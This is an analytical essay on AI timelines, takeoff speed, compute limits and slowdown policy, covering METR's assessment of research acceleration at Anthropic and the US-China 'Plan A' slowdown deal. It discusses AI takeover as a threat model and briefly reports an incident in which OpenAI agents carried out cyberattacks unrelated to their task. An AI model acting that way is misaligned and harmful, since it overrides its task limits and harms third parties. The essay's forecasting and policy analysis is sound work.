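| Limited by compute | Compute-based models of the date, Forethought on the US and China in 2035 | The chance that compute is what causes the delay |
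| Late and sudden | Byrnes's ranges for a new method | Any probability for the combination |
| Deliberate slowdown | The 30% risk of derailment by regulation in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | The chance of an international agreement, and how long it would last |

Eli Lifland's forecasts come closest to giving a probability for each scenario. His dates for the Automated Coder imply a roughly 38% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030, if the probability rises steadily between mid-2027 and mid-2032. In December 2025 he also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder in under a year. Multiplying the two gives about 11% for the early and fast scenario, and leaves about 27% for the early but slow one.

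This calculation repeats the mistake from the start of the section, because the 30% covers arrivals at any date. Early arrivals tend to have faster takeoffs in his project's model, so the early-and-fast figure should be higher than 11%, but it can't exceed 30%. The Automated Coder also comes before transformative AI, so 38% is probably too high for the grid's early date. Neither forecast covers who builds the AI. It's still striking that a co-author of *AI 2027* has published numbers that seem to make an early, slow takeoff more likely than an early, fast one.

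On the likelihood of a compute-limited future, Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and compute-based models put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. But AGI could arrive in that decade for many reasons. A forecast of the date can't distinguish a delay caused by scarce chips, which would make the takeoff slow, from one caused by a missing idea, which could make it fast.

The late-and-sudden scenario has the least support. To use Steven Byrnes's ranges for the date and the takeoff, a forecaster still needs a probability that today's methods will fail. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also expect AGI to come late, but without an intelligence explosion, so their forecast belongs to a different scenario.

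Most forecasts give no probability for a deliberate slowdown because they assume there won't be one. Christiano's one-third, for example, applies only if developers don't slow down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do give an estimate, 30%, but it covers any regulation that would prevent AGI by 2043, including clumsy national laws. They also made it long before the present debate about slowing down.

Surveys could fill some of these gaps cheaply. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI, including collections of specialized systems, would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are paid for. The median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years.

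The median dates for half of the tasks and for 90% of them are 15 years apart, but the median gap between each respondent's own two dates could be longer or shorter. Each person answered all the questions, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues could have calculated these gaps and checked whether people with early dates also expected short gaps, but they reported the milestones separately. They also didn't ask who would build the AI.

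Scenario probabilities also need a date, because expert views can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines fell out of favor during 2025, and how in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Combining a timeline forecast from one of those years with a takeoff forecast from the other would mix two different views of AI.

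### Likelihood is not the same as importance

Someone deciding what to prepare for should also ask how much they could change in each scenario. Forethought calls this "leverage", and multiplies it by the probability:

priority of a scenario = probability × leverage

If a scenario has a 10% chance and your work would do five times as much good there as in a scenario with a 40% chance, you should give more weight to the less likely one. (The products are 50 and 40.)

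Forethought estimates leverage for its 2027, 2035 and 2045 futures but leaves readers to judge how likely each date is. It distinguishes two ways to help. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to improve a future without a takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

Preventing a takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well. Two researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if there is no takeover by multiplying the chances of avoiding four problems: control of almost everything by fewer than 20 people, other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, leaders without good enough values, and failures of reflection or cooperation. For 2035, Mia's figures were 80% × 96% × 65% × 55%, or 27%.

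| AI research automated by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's published figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

Both researchers rate 2035 highest. In 2027, a very fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, China is more likely to dominate, and both researchers think extreme concentration of power is more likely under China than under the United States.

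The calculation also depends on how much anyone could reduce the risk. Each person could probably do more about an early takeover, because fewer people would be working on the problem and today's safety researchers have close ties to the leading companies. A later takeover would give them time to train more researchers and invest their money. Effective altruism, the movement that funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year.

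Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work on takeover risk now should focus on the earlier dates, and that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035 because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favors dates more than ten years away, mainly because a takeover seems less likely then.

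The two sets of estimates can favor work on different futures. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 future and by 1 point in the 2035 future. With Mia's values, the 2027 work scores 0.315 and the 2035 work 0.27, so the researcher has more leverage in 2027. With Will's values, the scores are 0.066 and 0.068, a slight advantage for 2035. If the researcher thinks the 2035 future is twice as likely as the 2027 one, the 2035 work comes out clearly ahead with both sets of values.

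Forethought has low confidence in these numbers. Mia calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the chance of avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation. Before the exercise, they expected a better future with longer timelines. Afterwards, they said a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timelines first.

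Mia and Will also disagree by a factor of about five on the value of the 2027 future. Most of the gap comes from one input, the chance that people with good enough values end up with power, which Mia puts at 57% and Will at 16%. Since each estimate is a product of four conditional probabilities, it could be too low for the same reasons as the 0.4% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The ranking of the dates is more reliable than the estimates, because an error that affects all three dates by a similar factor cancels out when we compare them.

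Forethought compares only dates, and assumes that later takeoffs will usually be slower. Part of its advice to funders depends on this assumption, because a slow takeoff could give them months or years to hire human-level AI researchers to work on safety. In the late-and-sudden scenario, they would have almost no time to do this. They would still have had decades to save, but they would have to spend the money before anyone knew the takeoff was coming.

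## How does one piece of evidence change every answer at once?

Evidence about how fast AI research is speeding up affects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, how takeoff will unfold, what role compute will play and who will build it. The most detailed public evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers only one company, but it led several forecasters to move their dates forward by a year or more.

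### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and it let METR check the claim. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

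METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this finding applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

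METR is confident that the speedup wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, although compute kept growing. It guesses that about 80% of the current speedup comes from using AI to do research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup in late 2025 but can't explain why it has lasted. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

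There are several reasons to doubt the doubling:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much.
- Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or Anthropic's older scores may have been too low.
- The result depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
- The philosopher Toby Ord points out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. If you allow for that, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast.

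Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part Anthropic didn't redact. That's a fair reply, but it means outsiders can't check the main reason. The index could also understate the speedup. AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't accelerated much, even though AI has started solving some of the field's most famous open problems.

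### Updating the whole table

In the earlier illustrative table, an early arrival had a 50% chance, a fast takeoff 45% and a current leader 65%. Suppose a finding like METR's had an 80% chance of appearing by now if AI will arrive early with a fast takeoff, 40% if it will arrive early with a slow one, and 20% if it will arrive late. (These numbers are also invented.) To update the table, we multiply each row's probability by the matching figure, then divide each result by the total so that the rows add up to 100% again.

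| Combination | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, fast, current leader | 27% | 80% | 21.6% | 51% |
| Early, fast, someone else | 3% | 80% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Early, slow, current leader | 18% | 40% | 7.2% | 17% |
| Early, slow, someone else | 2% | 40% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Late, fast, current leader | 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Late, fast, someone else | 9% | 20% | 1.8% | 4% |
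| Late, slow, current leader | 14% | 20% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Late, slow, someone else | 21% | 20% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 42% | 100% |

An early arrival rises from 50% to 76%, a fast takeoff from 45% to 64%, and a current leader from 65% to 78%.

The evidence raises the overall chance that a current leader builds the AI, but only by making early arrival more likely. A current leader still has a 90% chance of building it if it arrives early and a 40% chance if it arrives late.

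The chance of a fast takeoff rises partly because the evidence makes an early arrival more likely, and early arrivals are more often fast. That effect alone would have raised the chance to 53%. The other 11 points come from the assumption that, among early arrivals, a doubling is twice as likely to appear before a fast takeoff as before a slow one.

The probability of the early-but-slow scenario hardly changes. Evidence raises a scenario's probability only if the evidence is more likely under that scenario than on average across all scenarios, and 40% is close to the average of 42%. A forecaster who thinks that early, slow takeoffs would usually begin with a doubling like this one should use a figure higher than 40%, and would then learn less about takeoff speed from the doubling.

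### What a doubling implies for each question

**The date.** The AI Futures Project assumes that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. If so, doubling the pace of progress means gaining 2.2 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.1. If the whole industry kept up that pace from the start of 2027 through 2030, developers would meet a requirement of 6 orders of magnitude in late 2029, instead of late 2035 at the old pace. A doubling that lasted only a year would bring the date forward much less.

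A doubled pace shortens the takeoff, but by how much depends mostly on whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace. At a constant doubled pace, it takes five years. If the doubled pace itself doubles every year from now on, it takes about 26 months, and if it doubles every six months, about 18 months. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

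If training compute is still growing at its old pace, algorithms and data must account for all the extra progress. At the industry-wide rates, compute contributes 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms 0.48. For the total to double while compute stays at 0.70, algorithms would have to contribute 1.66, about three and a half times as much as before. Anthropic's own rates may differ, but the calculation shows why doubling the overall pace is harder than doubling the pace of algorithmic research.

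This counts against the compute-limited scenario but doesn't rule it out. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If the speedup comes from extra spending on experiments and on running AI assistants, as Whitfill and colleagues' model would suggest, it should fade when spending growth slows.

**The builder.** METR studied only Anthropic's models, so its report can't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its rivals, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on the public version of the index in mid-November.

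Other leading companies also report that AI is speeding up their work. According to *2027* by The Random Archivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. The evidence therefore favors today's leaders as a group more clearly than it favors any one of them.

Public comparisons could also miss a large lead. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its rivals presumably have unreleased models too.

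### How one team's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has published several forecasts over the past year, so we can see how much the same people changed their forecasts after each round of evidence. Its November forecast is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, so comparing the dates alone understates the change.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
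|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first change came from coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the time horizons of new models were growing faster than expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks to completing one-year tasks, in both cases 80% of the time.

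The August update changed the dates only slightly. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team judged that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*.

Then METR published its report. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. (Being ahead of *AI 2027* doesn't contradict the August judgment, which combined many measures, while the November comparison uses only one.)

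The November forecast is also a joint forecast of an early date and a quick takeoff. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, the Superhuman AI Researcher will almost certainly have arrived earlier in 2027, less than a year before. The team therefore gives at least a 35% chance to an early first milestone followed by a short gap. Lifland's older numbers, which implied about 11% for the early and fast scenario, are clearly out of date, although they covered a longer takeoff, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

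One of the team's methods is a large version of the table above. From their model's simulations, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because the speedup in the remaining runs was growing more slowly than in most of the first set.

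Among the simpler methods tried, extending the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the earliest dates, fewer than 4% of the August runs had a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November. When a model gives such a low probability to something that seems to have happened, its inputs or the model itself may be wrong. The runs that match the new observation could still be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

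The simpler methods don't provide much independent support either, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Someone who has already updated on METR's report shouldn't treat the team's new forecast as separate evidence, because METR's report was the forecast's largest single source. Applying the same update twice in the illustrative table would raise the probability of an early arrival from 76% to 92%.

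Other forecasters responded more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have made much of this update months earlier, when the companies were already reporting faster progress.

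### Sixteen-minute tasks

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are looking at the wrong data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. On real work inside those companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes (OpenAI) or nine minutes (Google). The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

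Estimates based on the capability index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure (almost nine hours versus 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as the Google figure. Some gap was expected because METR's benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the project might need only a tenth as long. That difference would explain at most a factor of ten.

How much this delays transformative AI depends on how fast the real-world figure grows. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. AI would close it in 20 months if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, as benchmark time horizons recently have, or in five years if it doubled once a year. Naam argues that the slower case is closer to the truth, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

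Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. People probably give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which would lower its success rate. Naam's data could also be consistent with METR's finding. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute tasks could speed up research a lot if people split their work into small pieces and run many assistants at once. METR found that most of the speedup comes from this kind of assistance.

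But an AI that needs a person to divide up the work can't run a research program alone, and the fastest takeoffs depend on AI that can. So Naam's data is stronger evidence against a fast takeoff than against the doubling that METR reports.

### Evidence that nobody outside can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

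Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" to speed up too. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published much more detailed data.

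Anthropic's August statement shows why access matters. In public, the company said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version that it had plausibly passed that level, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached a factor of two. It has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed that level.

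METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

It's hard to tell which way Anthropic's interests would bias the result, because investors may like fast progress, but admitting to it also brings costly safety commitments. METR reached its own conclusion, and the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The redactions are therefore a reason to trust the finding less, but not to ignore it.

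Trusting the evidence less means moving the three likelihoods in the table closer together. If they are 60%, 45% and 35% instead of 80%, 40% and 20%, the probability of an early arrival rises from 50% to only 61%, that of a fast takeoff from 45% to 52%, and that of a current leader from 65% to 70%.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

An indicator is useful if it would develop differently in different scenarios. Faster coding is a weak indicator because it would fit nearly all of them. The table gives rough guesses at how three better indicators would develop if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

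| Indicator | Early and fast | Early but slow | Limited by compute | Late and sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, compared with 2024–2025 | Over 4 times during 2027 | 2 to 3 times, with little further rise | Falls back when compute growth slows | Falls back even while compute is growing |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Nearly all by the end of 2027 | Nearly all, but closer to 2030 | Rises mainly when larger models arrive | Levels off, and larger models don't help |
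| Real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Days long by late 2027 | Days long a year or more later | Hours long | Stuck at minutes or hours |

The pace of progress is the most important of the three, but public benchmarks measure it late because companies keep their best models to themselves for months. A second assessment like METR's would help a lot, especially at a different company. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity has improved and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so it doesn't depend on anyone choosing tasks that are easy to grade. But better prediction of text doesn't necessarily make AI better at research.

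Anthropic estimates that AI led about a quarter of its research work in August, up from almost none earlier in the year. TheZvi reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended that trend and found that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the share is still below half at the end of 2027, the early and fast scenario will look much less likely. OpenAI also has a public target of building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

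AI companies have a harder time measuring discoveries and revenue in a flattering way. METR's *Notes* include work by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush on whether AI has sped up discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms. Of these, algorithms matter most for takeoff because better ones directly improve AI. Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Growth has slowed since then. If it stays slow while research speeds up, investors may not pay for the chips that a slow takeoff would need.

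The forecast of who builds transformative AI depends on whether rivals keep up as progress speeds up. If Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones while the pace of progress doubles again, methods must be spreading quickly, or someone must be stealing them. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

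The late and sudden scenario is the hardest to test within two years. If progress stalled despite plentiful compute, the scenario would become more likely, but nobody would know whether the missing idea was one year away or thirty.

Forecasters should also update when nothing happens. Suppose that by the end of 2027 the pace of progress has still not passed four times the old rate. Suppose also that the chance of this was 20% if AI arrives early with a fast takeoff, 80% if it arrives early with a slow one, and 90% if it arrives late. Starting from the table after METR's report, the probability of an early arrival falls from 76% to 55%, that of a fast takeoff from 64% to 37%, and that of a current leader from 78% to 68%. An early arrival would still be slightly more likely than it was before METR's report, but a fast takeoff would be less likely.

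## If development is deliberately slowed, what happens to the other answers?

A policy that delays transformative AI usually also changes how fast takeoff is, how much compute is available and who builds the AI. While developers wait, chips may accumulate and rivals may catch up. Takeoff could then be faster than it would have been without the delay, and someone else could lead it.

### Three ways to slow down

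Governments could ban large training runs while chip factories keep working, or they could limit chips as well. Or only the leading companies could slow down, by choice or because their own governments make them.

In this invented example, the leading company is one year (1.1 orders of magnitude) away from the first milestone, and superintelligence takes another 2 orders of magnitude. Both bans last three years. During the bans, algorithms improve by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, about half the recent rate, and growth in compute adds another 0.4 a year if chips are unrestricted. Afterwards, total growth returns to 1.1 a year. In the last row there is no ban, but the leader works at half speed while a rival six months behind continues as before.

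| Policy | First milestone | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | After 1 year | 1.8 years | After 2.8 years | The leader |
| Ban on large training runs | After 3 years | 1.0 years | After 4.0 years | Whoever has stored up the most chips |
| The same ban, with limits on chips | After 3.3 years | 1.8 years | After 5.1 years | Probably one of today's leaders |
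| Only the leader slows down | After 1.5 years | 1.8 years | After 3.3 years | The rival |

The three-year ban on training runs delays superintelligence by only 1.2 years and shortens the takeoff by about nine months. When the ban ends, developers can use all their stored chips at once, and their first big training run goes well past the first milestone. Limiting chips as well nearly doubles the delay and keeps the takeoff at its original length.

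If only the leading developer slows down, transformative AI arrives six months later and a different developer builds it first. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader's methods would slow down too.

### How a pause could make takeoff faster

An illustrative model from November 2023 shows how a pause might backfire. It treats AI capability as the sum of three things, measured in orders of magnitude: the money spent on training, the operations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36. Each of the three has a ceiling, and takeoff ends when all of them have reached their ceilings.

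Since the starting point and the ceilings are fixed, the amount of improvement left at the start of takeoff is always the same. A policy can only change how much of that improvement comes from each source. If developers reach 36 with bigger budgets and more chips, their software must be less efficient, so more of the remaining improvement is in software, which AI can improve fastest.

In the model, spending more on training also increases the number of AI copies that can do research, because the computers used for training can then run the new AI. A hundred times as much spending trains an AI ten times as large on ten times as much data, and the larger computers can run ten times as many copies of it. The modeler assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so these copies would do about three times as much research.

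The modeler tested this by having developers use up their room for higher spending three times as fast before takeoff. Takeoff's top speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year with the first effect alone, and from 24 to 52 with both. These speeds are absurdly high and some of the inputs are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. Raising investment in Tom Davidson's more detailed model also made takeoff faster.

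The modeler expects a pause in software research to have a similar effect, because budgets and chips would keep growing while software did not improve. In the model, extra spending speeds up an early takeoff but not a late one, since by then developers would have reached the spending ceiling anyway.

Similar reasoning applies to pauses. The table shows a two-year halt to algorithmic progress that ends before takeoff. Compute grows at its recent rate in the early case and only as fast as chips get cheaper in the late case.

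| | Early takeoff | Late takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Growth from algorithms, outside the pause | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| How long the pause delays takeoff | 10 months | 18 months |
| Extra software gains left for the takeoff, in orders of magnitude | 0.57 | 0.25 |

So a pause before an early takeoff gains less time and leaves more for AI to improve quickly afterwards.

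### What if chips stop too?

The argument depends mostly on compute growing during the pause. If governments also froze compute, the same two-year pause would delay either takeoff by the full two years and produce no extra software gains.

Some of the model's other assumptions are also doubtful. AI that thinks for longer before answering needs more compute per task, so developers could run fewer copies than the model implies. The spending ceiling isn't fixed either, because the world keeps making more AI chips. Early spending therefore looks better than it does in the model, because it leaves less time for unused chips to accumulate, but a pause that doesn't cover chips looks worse.

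The model also calculates how fast takeoff could go if nobody controlled it. Governments that could enforce a pause might be able to keep takeoff below that speed.

Finally, the model doesn't account for how people use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of such weak AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

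*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, which draws on *AI 2040: Plan A*, also argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what happens during it. A long pause before the invention of the transformer would have produced safety research that researchers mostly had to discard. The piece argues that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can be worse than none, because it uses up political will and leaves more chips in the world.

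### Was Altman consistent?

Sam Altman's plans for chip factories are a good test of these links. A year after his 2023 argument about overhang, he was trying to raise money to make more chips, and the figure people discussed was $7 trillion.

His defenders had several replies to the charge of inconsistency:

- Once AGI exists, investors will pour trillions into chips anyway. New factories take about five years to start producing, so beginning early would spread out a build-up that is coming in any case.
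- Companies put new AI chips to work at once, so developers see problems as they scale up. The dangerous case is the opposite one, where nobody invests for 20 years while chips become 256 times cheaper. What costs $7 trillion today would then cost $27 billion, and someone could suddenly afford it.
- AI chips suit particular designs, so a very different kind of AI might not run well on them.

The last reply is weak, because factories can switch to whichever chips sell best, and a larger supply makes every kind cheaper. The critics also pointed out that speeding AI up doesn't always slow takeoff. If all of the next century's progress happened overnight, takeoff would last a day. And if everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then carried on, AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be just as fast. A policy's effect on takeoff depends on which obstacle it removes, and Altman implied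 in his argument about overhang that the main obstacle was chips.

The critics are probably right, mainly because of timing. Factories begun in 2024 would have started producing around 2029. If AGI arrived at about that time, the new chips would mostly have sped up the takeoff instead of making AGI arrive sooner.

### A scenario built around a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, traces the effects of one slowdown. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal to slow development in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal rather than predicting it, but intends the effects that follow as predictions.

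The deal to slow development changes every other answer. Companies have to publish their research, so dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments hold back software progress but let compute keep growing, and they monitor where the chips are. The takeoff lasts about ten years because companies move toward superintelligence slowly and together.

The plan lets compute grow, which seems odd given the argument about overhang. Its co-author gives two reasons in the essay on counterintuitive insights. The first is that inspectors can find and guard chips, while algorithms leak. The second is that plentiful compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as AI that reasons in readable text.

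A slowdown would require very good monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in very large data centers and customer records lead to many of the rest. Plan A's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The co-author estimates that such a project could use 38% of all progress in capabilities if research were published, compared with 7% under strict secrecy.

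These numbers are reassuring only if powerful AI needs a lot of compute. A comment in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* defends the plan's takeoff model because sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute seem rare. But if Steven Byrnes is right about a brain-like method, monitoring chips won't help much. At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each, 100,000 hidden chips could do his 2×10²² operations in under ten minutes.

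### What happens if the deal breaks down?

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piled near a fire. Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a software takeoff about five times as fast.

| Deal breaks down in | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed of takeoff | A takeoff that would have lasted a year |
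|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times as fast | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times as fast | 14 hours |

The 2040 figure comes from extending a rough estimate over four orders of magnitude. Under the plan, compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for most of the 2030s, and that range gives anything from about 240 to 1,600 times. Training and experiments also take time, so the takeoff would probably last longer than 14 hours. But even a takeoff of a few weeks would leave people little chance to react.

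If the deal broke down, more companies and countries could also build transformative AI, because many would have the chips and everyone would know the algorithms, including those the deal had banned as too dangerous. In the grid of scenarios, this future differs from the deliberate slowdown in its takeoff, which would last under a year instead of over five years.

The plan addresses cheating through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. If either side cheats, the other can destroy its data centers, and both fall back on small reserves of chips.

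Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because neither side fires, but here the threat has to be credible even though carrying it out would destroy both sides' data centers. Both sides would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute, but only a tenth as much in reserve.

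Forethought leans toward the opposite order, stopping chip production first and letting AI improve slowly through software. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips, whereas reversing Plan A would mean destroying data centers that people depended on. The drawback is that software leaks, and 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more in a world with little compute.

The co-author estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The same person gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. If half of all deals failed and each failure reduced the chance of a great future to 20%, Plan A's overall chance would be about 58%. If every failure ended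 in disaster, it would be about 48%, still more than twice the chance with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses about their own plan, but on those numbers the risk of a breakdown isn't enough reason to reject the plan.

Other critics think the deal is incomplete or unlikely to happen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal covers how governments would watch and threaten each other but not how they would make decisions together. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the deal to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

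### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task.

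Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to each company, having companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan would therefore slow the leading developers and try to prevent others from overtaking them.

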